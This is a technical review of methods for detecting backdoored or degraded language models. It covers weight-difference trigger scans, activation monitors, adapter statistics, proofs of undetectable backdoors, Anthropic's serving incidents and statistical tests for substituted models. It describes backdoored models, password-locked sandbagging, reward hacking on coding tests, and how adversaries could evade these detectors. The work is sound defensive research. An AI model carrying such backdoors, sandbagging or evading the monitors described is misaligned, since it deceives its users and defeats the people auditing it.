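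To compare models, the team expressed scores in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Prompts with the Harry Potter trigger scored 204, and near misses scored 3.7. A sleeper agent made by other researchers scored 14.9 on its trigger and 6.1 on near misses. The score was 26 for a version of Gemma 2 that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contains a password. Political censorship in two Chinese models produced much lower scores. On sensitive questions about China, Qwen2.5 scored 5.0 and DeepSeek scored 0.9, and for DeepSeek neither of the relevant groups reached the top ten.

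These rankings are good, but some group ranks first in every model, including a clean one. The team's comparison line marks the top 5%, so about 26 of the 518 groups will exceed it in any model. Their main results give no false-alarm rate over clean models, so an auditor cannot yet tell from a ranking whether there is anything to find. The team also wrote a few of the groups to be close to a trigger, assuming that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar.

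The score may simply detect that the suspect model received special training on a subject. While the Harry Potter backdoor was being trained, the signal crossed the 5% line within a few dozen steps, when the backdoor was still misfiring on many innocent prompts. The researchers raise a similar doubt about their best result, which came from a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The relevant group ranked first out of 518, but nearly all of that model's later training was on graded tasks, so the ranking might have been the same without any cheating.

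The method takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run for every suspect, and all the models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters. It helps least when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters. No ordinary prompt is close in meaning to such a string, so the score may never lead the auditor to it unless the auditor's collection happens to contain it.

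## Taking a single measurement from a model's weights

A tester who holds both the suspect model's file and a trusted reference can subtract one from the other. For each matrix of weights, the difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}$$

The weight difference $\Delta W$ between the suspect model and the reference captures every change to the weights, including changes that no test prompt would reveal, and can be computed without running the suspect. If the reference is clean, any backdoor stored in the weights must be in $\Delta W$, along with all the harmless changes.

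The simplest measurement of the difference is its size, usually the Frobenius norm $\|\Delta W\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Size is a poor guide to tampering. Quantising a model changes nearly all of its weights and usually does little harm. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change most of them, and the changes are larger if the developer trains for longer or raises the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. But the weights of Tanveer's backdoored Phi-2 had hardly changed. More useful methods therefore measure which inputs the difference affects or in which directions it points.

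### Finding the trigger in the difference

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to recover the trigger itself from $\Delta W$. The test models are small language models fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggests an answer, and the models learn to answer correctly whether or not the suggestion is right. The backdoored models also learn to agree with the user, right or wrong, whenever the prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Without the phrase they answer about 88% of questions correctly, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor. The training data also contain decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which share a word with the trigger but are paired with honest answers. A method that only detected unusual prefixes would often return a decoy instead of the trigger.

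Khilar reasons that if a model has learned to react to a token, the matrices that process it early in the network must have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. To measure this, Khilar first records what each layer of the original model, which the tester trusts, receives for every token $k$ in the vocabulary. The model processes five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", each followed by $k$, and the vector $x_l[k]$ is the average input to the matrices of layer $l$. This takes under fifteen minutes on one graphics chip for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the tester can reuse the result for every later suspect model.

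The raw score of a token is the average length of the vector that the difference produces from this input:

$$r_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_l}\left\|\Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l[k]\right\|$$

Here $\mathcal M_l$ is the set of matrices that multiply the input to either the attention or the feed-forward part of layer $l$. The product $\Delta W x$ is the difference between the outputs of the suspect's matrix and the reference's matrix for the same input, so a high score means that the two matrices produce very different outputs for this token.

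Ranking tokens by raw score doesn't work because fine-tuning tends to amplify certain directions already in the original model, whatever the new training data contain. When Khilar ranked all tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the raw score therefore reflects the original model rather than a backdoor.

The remedy is to ask how unusual a score is for that particular token. The tester makes at least five clean fine-tunes of the same original model, plus one more to serve as the reference, and computes the raw scores for every pair among the five. This gives a normal average $\bar r_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$ for each token, and the standardised score is

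$$z_l(k) = \frac{r_l(k) - \bar r_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

Suppose one token has a raw score of 5.0, and its scores among clean pairs average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardised score is 0.4. Another token has a raw score of 2.0, but its scores among clean pairs average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its standardised score is 12. Ranking by raw score puts the first token on top, even though its score is ordinary among clean pairs. In three of Khilar's designs where both scores were tried on the same weights, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be on the suspect model's task, which a tester often won't know exactly.

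Finally, Khilar takes each token's highest standardised score across the first layers, discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and reports the highest-scoring token that remains. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, that token was "ledger", out of 49,152 candidates.

### How far Khilar's result goes

The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The same was true of all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the total excludes them because that model learned the capital-city task poorly. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing the trigger phrases for these tests, which makes the result much more convincing than most in this area. However, the sample is smaller than it looks because the 14 models share only six phrases, with several models trained on each phrase from different random seeds. The two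 phrases used on GPT-2 also influenced the later choice of which layers to scan.

A tester who recovers "ledger" can try likely completions and confirm the backdoor by running the model. Even without the full trigger, the tester can make the backdoor less effective by deleting the recovered token from incoming prompts. In another six designs, this cut the share of triggered prompts that worked from 100% to 5% on average.

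Khilar also uses these scores for the easier task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all. The method flags a model if its highest standardised score anywhere in the scan exceeds the highest from clean models not used in the standardisation. At first this flagged two of six clean models. Both had been fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so their weight differences were unusually small everywhere, which made the comparison with normal fine-tunes unreliable. Rescaling each difference to the typical size for clean models removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. But zero false alarms in six is weak evidence, because a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still raise no alarm on six of them about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker still because Khilar found the fix by examining the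 two models that had been wrongly flagged.

The experiments have several limitations. The main tests used models with at most half a billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, Khilar tried only the raw score, which put the trigger word between 370th and 666th place. The task was synthetic, one training example in eight contained the trigger, and there was only one kind of bad behaviour. Khilar kept the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model) fixed during training, which made the problem harder because earlier methods had found triggers by looking for changed embeddings.

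The method also finds only a trace of the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked on 97% of prompts. One Qwen model had lost its backdoor in later training, yet the scan still ranked its trigger first. Similarly, the attention features in Antoun and colleagues' experiments reliably indicated a trigger but had hardly any effect on the language switch. Khilar also demonstrates that an adversary who knew the statistic could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

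### Watching the directions of change while the model runs

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight difference to decide what to monitor in the running model. They begin with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each part measures the input along one direction $v_i$, scales the result by $\sigma_i$, and adds it to the output along one direction $u_i$. Some kinds of tampering produce a recognisable pattern of parts. Removing a refusal direction $\hat r$ from the output of a matrix $W$ changes $W$ by $-\hat r\hat r^\top W$, so the simplest form of abliteration leaves a difference with exactly one part. Fine-tuning generally leaves many parts, and the strongest ones may correspond to the behaviour the training added.

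In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from the attention part and the 20 strongest from the feed-forward part. While the model handles ordinary traffic, their monitor computes the cosine between each token's activations and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values for that direction. It then flags any later input that produces a cosine outside one of these ranges. The weights supply only the directions, so the alarm is based on activations and applies to a particular input, not the model as a whole.

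They tested nine setups on Llama 2 7B models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The latest version of the paper gives these rates, where LoRA means training a small add-on to the model, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

| How the backdoor got in | Triggered completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats | False alarms on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
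| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
| LoRA, any of several trigger words | 66.67% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 99.81% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

The paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine setups, but its table lists 66.67% for one of them. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect this result was low because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the chats that set the normal ranges. They repeated the experiment with rarer words and call the result much better. Alarms raised before the model starts its answer rose from 27% to 53%, but by the end of the answer the monitor had flagged 69.70%, hardly more than before. Common words therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the repeat may not be a fair test, because it used an older training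 set that made the model somewhat incoherent.

That older training set also shows how much a detection rate depends on the test models. In an earlier version of the paper, the monitor flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of completions for the three kinds of trigger under full fine-tuning. After Zhong and Raghunathan prepared cleaner data and retrained the backdoored models, the rates rose to 100%, 100% and 93%. They attribute the improvement to the new models, so someone testing a real suspect model cannot know which set of figures applies.

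The false-alarm rates have some theory behind them. Suppose the monitor has seen $n-1$ ordinary inputs and receives one more from the same source. Each of the $n$ inputs is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the new one sets a record high with probability $1/n$, and a record low with the same probability. With $t$ directions,

$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}$$

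The monitor skips the last three of the model's 32 layers, which leaves $29 \times 40 = 1{,}160$ directions. It keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's. With ranges set from about 45,000 chats, the bound is roughly 10%. The measured rates are far lower, probably because one odd input tends to fall outside many ranges at once, and because the monitor ignores very small excesses. The calculation also assumes that traffic stays the same. If customers started asking about something new, they would set off a burst of alarms.

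Even a 0.5% false-alarm rate means 500 false alarms a day for a service with 100,000 daily requests, and few services would receive more than a handful of triggered prompts in that time. Somebody also has to look at the first alarm a trigger sets off, because the monitor widens its range after each alarm and may well miss the same trigger the second time.

One comparison does support using weights to choose the directions. In a model with a poisoned-feedback backdoor, Zhong and Raghunathan tried directions derived from contrasting sentences, as in Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents. These separated harmful from harmless requests but couldn't cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. A direction from the weight difference in one of the early layers could separate them cleanly, and whether a request was harmful did not affect it. This direction was only the twelfth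 strongest in its matrix, so monitoring only the top few would have missed it.

However, a strong direction isn't evidence of tampering. Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same decomposition to official instruction-tuned models and looked at which chats were most extreme along each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to prompts that invited them, while OLMo did so in 26% and Llama in 6%. The developers evidently trained Qwen to use emoji, or at least trained it on data full of them. A tester who uses the method this way to find out what fine-tuning added will only discover behaviour that occurs in the chats, so a backdoor won't appear if none of them contains its trigger.

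### Spectral measures without a reference

All of this requires the model that the fine-tuning started from. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the suspect model's weights without subtraction, and got perfect detection on some models and nearly random results on others.

Other reference-free measures summarise the whole set of singular values, called the spectrum. The best known is the heavy-tail exponent computed by a tool called WeightWatcher. It takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$ of $W^\top W$ for each layer and fits a power law to the largest ones:

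$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

In a matrix of independent random numbers of similar size, the eigenvalues stay within a limited range. Training pushes some of them far beyond that range, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a longer tail. The tool's developers found that averages of such exponents, computed without any test data, tracked test accuracy among published models of the same family. The exponent is therefore a measure of how well a model was trained, and it might help to spot a badly trained or badly damaged one.

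It is much less promising for detecting a backdoor that someone added by fine-tuning, and a standard inequality shows why. If $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_i'$ are the singular values before and after a change, then

$$\sum_i (\sigma_i' - \sigma_i)^2 \le \|\Delta W\|_F^2$$

In Khilar's experiments, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by only 0.06–0.11% of their norm. A matrix with 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and a norm of 100 typically has singular values around $100/\sqrt{1000} \approx 3.2$, and a fine-tune of this size has a norm of about 0.1. It could move one singular value by at most 0.1, and only if the others stayed the same. The largest values, which make up the tail, would move by less than about 3%, so a backdoor of similar size would hardly alter $\alpha$. Layers and models differ from one another by far more than that for ordinary reasons, and the tester cannot remove these differences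 without a reference to subtract.

### Adapters, and what happens in larger models

Several teams in the TrojAI programme worked on weight analysis, including one with Michael Mahoney, who co-developed the theory behind WeightWatcher. Reese and colleagues say the approach works less well on larger models because the signal becomes statistically insignificant among so many weights. They consider trigger reconstruction, which requires running the model, more powerful but much slower. They also found that a detector that worked for one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed for another.

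The best place to see the decline is in adapters. An adapter is a small file that modifies a large model without replacing it. In the usual kind, LoRA, it stores two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ for each weight matrix it modifies, and their product, times a constant, is the change:

$$\Delta W = c\,BA$$

The number of columns in $B$ is the adapter's rank, often 8, 16 or 32. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters. They are convenient to inspect because the file already contains the weight difference, so the tester doesn't have to subtract one model's weights from another's.

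Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that classify prompts as either harmless or attempts to override a model's instructions. The backdoored ones call any prompt harmless if it begins with a certain citation of a technical standard. Lelle's main statistic takes the size of each change, corrects it for the dimensions of the matrix, and measures how much the results vary across all the adapter's matrices:

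$$f_m = \frac{\|\Delta W_m\|_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}}, \qquad S = \operatorname{std}_m(f_m)$$

The value of $S$ is large if the training changed some matrices much more than others. Computing it takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. On adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, it separated clean from backdoored ones perfectly. Lelle then repeated the test on two other base models. The table gives the AUC for $S$ and for a plainer statistic, the average of the $f_m$:

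| Base model | Clean / backdoored adapters | AUC of the variation $S$ | AUC of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 / 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 / 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 / 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

At 7 billion parameters, none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. The reason is fairly clear from the raw values. The backdoor raised $S$ by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the small model, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation on the larger one. Most of the variation on the larger model came from the random seed. All the adapters trained from seed 1 had values between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of $10^{-5}$), and all those from seed 2 between 6.14 and 6.38, whether or not they contained a backdoor. A tester who only has the finished adapter usually doesn't know the seed.

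Training more clean adapters wouldn't fix this. Lelle points out that it would raise the alarm threshold and reduce sensitivity. Lelle suggests looking for a comparison that removes the effect of the seed, which might do better.

Model size alone doesn't explain why $S$ fails, since it also failed on Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than the 1.5B model on which it had worked perfectly. In Llama, the backdoor raised the size of the changes more evenly, so the average detected it but the variation didn't. However, this test used only three clean and three backdoored adapters. A meaningless statistic would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, and Lelle's comparison for Llama covers ten statistics. The perfect score at 1.5B is also less reliable than it looks, because its threshold is the highest of only four clean values. By the earlier argument about record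 highs, a fifth clean adapter has a one in five chance of exceeding it.

Thresholds don't carry over between adapters of different ranks, even for the same model. On Qwen 1.5B, the threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. The adapter's configuration file lists its rank, so a tester can allow for it, but only by training a new set of clean adapters for each rank.

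A tester with enough labelled examples can train a classifier on many such features at once. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) does this for Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. According to Khilar, it used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model and is one of several detectors with an AUC of 1.00. The test adapters came from different random seeds than the training adapters, which rules out the seed problem Lelle ran into. However, the standard setup modifies only the attention matrices of a single layer, while Lelle's adapters modify seven matrices in every layer, which is closer to what people publish. A tester would also need to produce 100 backdoored adapters per base model that resemble whatever a stranger might have planted.

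### Backdoors that no practical test of the weights can find

Better statistics will not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data. Let $D$ be any detector that runs in a reasonable time (polynomial time, formally). For a suitably constructed backdoor,

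$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{backdoored})=1] - \Pr[D(\text{clean})=1]\big| \le \operatorname{negl}(\lambda)$$

The left-hand side is the gap between the detector's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. The right-hand side shrinks extremely fast as the security parameter $\lambda$ grows, as it does for a good encryption key. In practice, this means the detector has an AUC of 0.5, so it can flag 90% of these backdoored models only by also flagging 90% of the clean ones.

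The proof covers a narrow class of models, those that learn over random features. The first layer of such a model consists of random numbers that stay fixed, and training changes only what follows. Whoever trains the model uses the agreed algorithm and data but secretly controls the supposedly random numbers. According to Khilar's summary, the proof applies to two kinds of two-layer network and assumes that two problems, Continuous LWE and sparse PCA, are hard to solve. Both involve distinguishing pure noise from noise with a faint hidden pattern. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve them, but nobody has proved it.

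Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to a large class of deep networks and prove a stronger guarantee. In their construction, the distributions of backdoored and honestly trained models are close in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event. A detector's alarm is such an event, so the gap between its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate can't exceed this distance, even if the detector has unlimited computing power. Their backdoor is unusual, though, in that it lets its owner find very different inputs for which the network gives nearly the same output. The proof that nobody else can find such inputs still needs cryptographic assumptions.

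Neither result describes the most common way of planting a backdoor in a language model, which is to add examples with the trigger to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this method can't achieve the same secrecy. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a set $S$ of examples according to $V$ and trains a model on them. If the backdoor works, the trained model misbehaves when $V(x)=1$ and behaves when $V(x)=0$, so its behaviour reveals the value of $V$. The attacker's training procedure has therefore learned the rule from the labelled examples, and anyone else with an equally large set could run the same procedure and learn it too. If the backdoor fails on at most a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and fires by mistake on at most a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, the copy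 $h$ satisfies

$$\Pr[h(x)\neq V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

A trigger rule too hard for a defender to learn is therefore also too hard to install by poisoning. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

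The argument only covers attackers whose secret reaches the model through the labels. It excludes anyone who edits the weights directly or controls the randomness of training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction. The defender also needs correctly labelled examples. Lelle's backdoor on the 1.5B model became reliable with about 25 triggered prompts among some 570 training examples, and Kaneko's defender would need a similar set. Someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model has no triggered prompts. Kaneko also limits the claim to reconstructing the rule, not to noticing that a backdoor exists. A poisoned backdoor could therefore be easy to reconstruct from examples but leave too faint a trace in the weights for a tester without examples to find.

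## Testing behaviour for lost quality or a substituted model

A tester who sees only a model's output has to rely on behavioural tests. These tests can catch faults in the serving software as well as in the weights, but each one covers very little, so a company can run many of them and still miss a fault that its customers notice.

### How two incidents got past Anthropic's tests

Before Anthropic releases a change to everyone, it runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and gives the change to a small "canary" group. These checks missed the three bugs of August 2025. According to Anthropic, one of them, a routing bug, began on 5 August and peaked on 31 August, when it sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so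 follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other. The bug barely affected customers who reached Claude through another company's cloud. At its peak it misrouted 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, and it affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

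Anthropic published such shares only for the routing bug. The bug that put stray Thai or Chinese characters into replies lasted from 25 to 28 August on Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September on Sonnet 4. The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. Whether it appeared depended on how many requests the chips processed together, which operations ran before or after it, and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but never reproduced it on Sonnet 4.

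An ordinary benchmark had little chance of detecting the routing bug in early August. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the bug makes half of those correct answers wrong on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, accuracy falls by 0.32 percentage points. To detect that reliably, a tester would need about 250,000 answers from before the bug and as many from after it (the formula is given below). If it affects 16% of requests, accuracy falls by 6.4 points, and about 680 answers from each period are enough. In either case, the test questions have to go through the same routing as customers' questions.

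Anthropic therefore intends, as its main remedy, to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, and replaced the fast approximate search for likely tokens with an exact one.

The faults in Claude Code in the spring of 2026 followed a similar pattern, although they did not involve servers or weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic explained them. The most instructive fault dates from 26 March. To save customers money, Anthropic had meant to clear a session's old reasoning once if the user had been away for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model gradually lost its record of why it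 had made earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug inside the company, and finding it took over a week. A battery of single questions could not have found it, because it appeared only when a session continued after more than an hour idle.

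The instruction to be brief that Anthropic added on 16 April limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic discovered the harm by ablation, deleting one line of the instructions at a time and rerunning a broad set of evaluations. It now runs such a set on each model for every change to these instructions.

The remaining cause was a deliberate decision to lower the default reasoning effort. Anthropic's tests had shown that this made the model slightly less capable but much faster, and the company judged the change worthwhile. Users disagreed, and it restored the old default a month later. The tests had measured the loss in capability, but the company misjudged how much loss users would accept.

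Waves of user complaints don't always lead to a clear fault. After users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex complained in 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found a mixture of small faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some encouraged by new features, but no single large problem. Status pages don't settle whether a model's answers have got worse either. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) concerns requests that returned errors, despite its title.

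### Tests that fail for different reasons

A battery helps with diagnosis only if its tests respond to different faults. Scores on ten sets of exam questions would mostly rise and fall together, and all ten sets would have missed the idle-session bug. The table gives a reasonable minimum set of tests. Its last column matters as much as the middle one because every test can also fail when the model has no fault.

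| Test | Faults that should change the result | Harmless causes of the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: questions with checkable answers | Weaker substitute, severe loss of precision | New answer format that the scorer rejects |
| Instruction following: formats, word limits, several constraints at once | Lost fine-tuning, extra hidden instructions | A default instruction that the provider documents |
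| Refusals: harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | Removed safety training | A new policy from the model's maker |
| Long inputs: facts at several depths in a long document | Truncated input, wrong server configuration | A lower advertised length limit |
| Tool use over several turns | Substitute model, lost reasoning history | Reworded tool descriptions |
| Output distribution: many sampled answers per prompt | Almost any change | Different temperature or repetition penalty |

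Whether a test detects a fault depends on the details of its design. Refusal tests need harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because an overcautious instruction raises refusals while the removal of safety training lowers them. If both happened, a single refusal rate over all prompts could stay the same. Long-input tests need short versions of the same questions, since the routing bug harmed short requests by sending them to servers set up for long ones. Tool-use tests should include pauses and interruptions if real users have them.

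*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to isolate faults. In its 900 tasks, AI agents pass messages to each other, and each task contains exactly one stimulus, planted to provoke one kind of failure. For example, the test of whether information survives gives one agent a unique identifier and checks how far down the chain it still appears word for word. The test of whether errors spread gives one agent a false statement and counts how many later replies rely on it.

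Mazumder and colleagues deliberately do not average the four resulting scores. An average would have hidden that Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B kept the identifier longer than GPT 4.1 mini (94.0% of the way against 80.3%) but let false statements into more of its later replies (20.7% against 17.7%). They also varied the strength of each stimulus to check that the scores moved in the right direction. All four did, although for leaks of private information the correlation was only 0.15 and its confidence interval included zero. A tester who builds a battery can run a similar check on a deliberately damaged copy of the model, and drop any test whose score the damage doesn't change.

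### Changed behaviour and lost capability

A lower score does not necessarily mean that a model has become less able. The best-known dispute about this began in July 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had let the model get worse.

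The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "not prime", even if it couldn't recognise a prime. When they added composite numbers, they found that the March version had mostly guessed "prime" and the June version had mostly guessed the opposite. The paper also reported that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, and the scorer counted those as a failure.

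Chen and colleagues answered part of the criticism in a revised version of the paper, which added composite numbers and still reported a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%. They partly explained the fall by the June model's weaker tendency to reason step by step when asked. This is also a change of behaviour, but it lowers accuracy for anyone who keeps using the old prompt.

Customers can reasonably complain about either kind of change. Software that runs a model's code automatically will break on formatting marks even if the code inside them is perfect. But the two kinds of change have different causes and remedies, so a battery should separate them. To do that, it needs equal numbers of questions for each possible answer, separate scores for format and content, and a retry with a reworded prompt. If the reworded prompt restores the score, the capability is probably still there. Anthropic's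 ablation of its own instructions in 2026 worked on the same principle.

### Answer flips

Average accuracy can also stay the same while a model changes a great deal. Suppose the original model and the suspect model each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. They may be right on the same 800, or the suspect model may have lost 100 correct answers and gained 100 others. The second case has 200 answer flips, which are questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. A customer who depends on the lost 100 would notice at once, even though accuracy is unchanged.

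Flips also occur when the model hasn't changed, because most services sample tokens at random. If a model answers an item correctly 90% of the time, two runs will disagree on it 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The tester should therefore run the reference model twice and count the flips between those runs. Only an excess over that number is evidence of a change. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the noise, but Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) object in *Model Equality Testing* that this checks only the most probable token at each step, although users usually sample from the whole distribution.

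Their data include a case that even counting flips would miss. They measured how far pairs of services differed in their output distributions and in their accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The two measures were only moderately related ($R^2 = 0.39$). Perplexity's version of Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-bit version of the same model both scored below 10%, but their outputs were very different. The first wrote faulty code, and the second wrote gibberish. Right-or-wrong scoring treats these as the same result, so the tester should keep the answers and read some of them.

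### How many questions a comparison needs

Small falls in accuracy require far more questions than most people expect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two accuracies and $\delta = p_1 - p_2$. If each model answers its own random set of questions, the number needed per model is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{\delta^2}$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall that is really there, $z_\beta = 0.84$. The squared sum is then 7.85. A fall from 80% to 78% gives

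$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.160 + 0.1716)}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}500$$

Detecting a difference of two points takes 13,000 answers in all. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of questions.

Giving both models the same questions helps a lot. The tester then works with the difference on each item, which is 1 if only the reference was right, −1 if only the suspect was right, and 0 otherwise. If $\psi$ is the share of items that flip, the variance of this difference is $\psi - \delta^2$, and

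$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,(\psi - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

With 6% of outcomes flipping (4% lost and 2% gained), this comes to 7.85 × 0.0596/0.0004, or about 1,170 questions. The saving shrinks as the models disagree more often. At 20% flips, the test needs about 3,900 questions. If one model's success on a question were unrelated to the other's, they would disagree on 33.2% of questions, and the test would need the original 6,500. Random sampling raises the flip rate, so the tester needs more questions and spends more money even if both models are sound.

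To test the result, the tester needs only the number of lost answers $b$ and gained answers $c$:

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

This is McNemar's test. With 1,170 questions, the example would produce about 47 lost and 23 gained answers, so $z \approx 2.9$, well above 1.96. Many public benchmarks have only a few hundred questions, which is enough to detect the 47-point gap that Zhang and colleagues found on a medical exam between the official Gemini-2.5-flash and the resellers' versions, but nearly useless for detecting a two-point decline.

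A tester who doesn't know in advance how large the change will be can ask questions in batches and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, treat this as a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and, before each batch, bets on how the scores of the two models will differ. The test raises an alarm if the gambler reaches 20 units. If the models behave alike, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Checking the data repeatedly normally increases false alarms, but this limit holds however often the tester checks.

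Researchers fine-tuned the safety training out of three models, producing ten altered versions of each, and tested whether the toxicity of their text differed from that of the originals. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B in almost 80% of runs, and the more altered ones needed fewer samples. False alarms stayed below 5%, but with only 24 runs per model, that means at most one false alarm. The test also has a tolerance setting, so an auditor can ignore changes too small to matter. Its main weakness is that it measures one score at a time, and a toxicity score is unlikely to change if a model only loses its ability to do arithmetic.

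### Testing whether two sources write alike

To look for a substitute, a tester can skip right and wrong answers altogether and ask whether the service's text could have come from the advertised model. Gao and colleagues introduced the standard version of this test in 2024. The tester collects several completions of each prompt from the reference, with distribution $P$, and from the service, with distribution $Q$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the two are:

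$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

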